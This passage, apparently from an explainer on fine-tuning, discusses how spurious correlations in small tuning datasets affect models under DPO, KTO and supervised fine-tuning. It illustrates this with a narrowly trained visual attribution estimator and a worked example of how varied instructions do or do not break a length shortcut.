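The models often did worse when the correlation was stronger, but not always. DPO and KTO could be relatively robust in mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning held up better on complex tasks with a lot of context. So broad pretraining did not fully protect the models from a flaw in a small dataset, and no method of further training was the most robust on every task. From these results, it is hard to tell whether the models lost useful features or only stopped relying on them. Testing this would require training the models further on data without the correlation and measuring how quickly performance recovered.

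A small example from vision-language models suggests that the second round of training can be narrow even when the first was broad. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* describes a way to estimate which parts of an image a model's answer depends on. When trained on one type of question, such as mathematics or computer code, the estimator scored between 0.65 and 0.75 on that type but only 0.50 to 0.61 on others, even though the underlying model could handle all of them.

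Using more varied instructions helps only if the variety breaks the spurious correlation. Suppose that in one set of tuning examples the longer of two answers is correct 90% of the time. Adding nine equally large tasks with the same flaw leaves the rule "choose the longer answer" at 90% accuracy, however different their subjects are. If length is unrelated to correctness in the nine new tasks, the rule's accuracy falls to 54%. But if each task also has a recognisable style, the model can learn to apply the rule only in the first task, just as the robot controllers used the look of a scene to identify its dataset.
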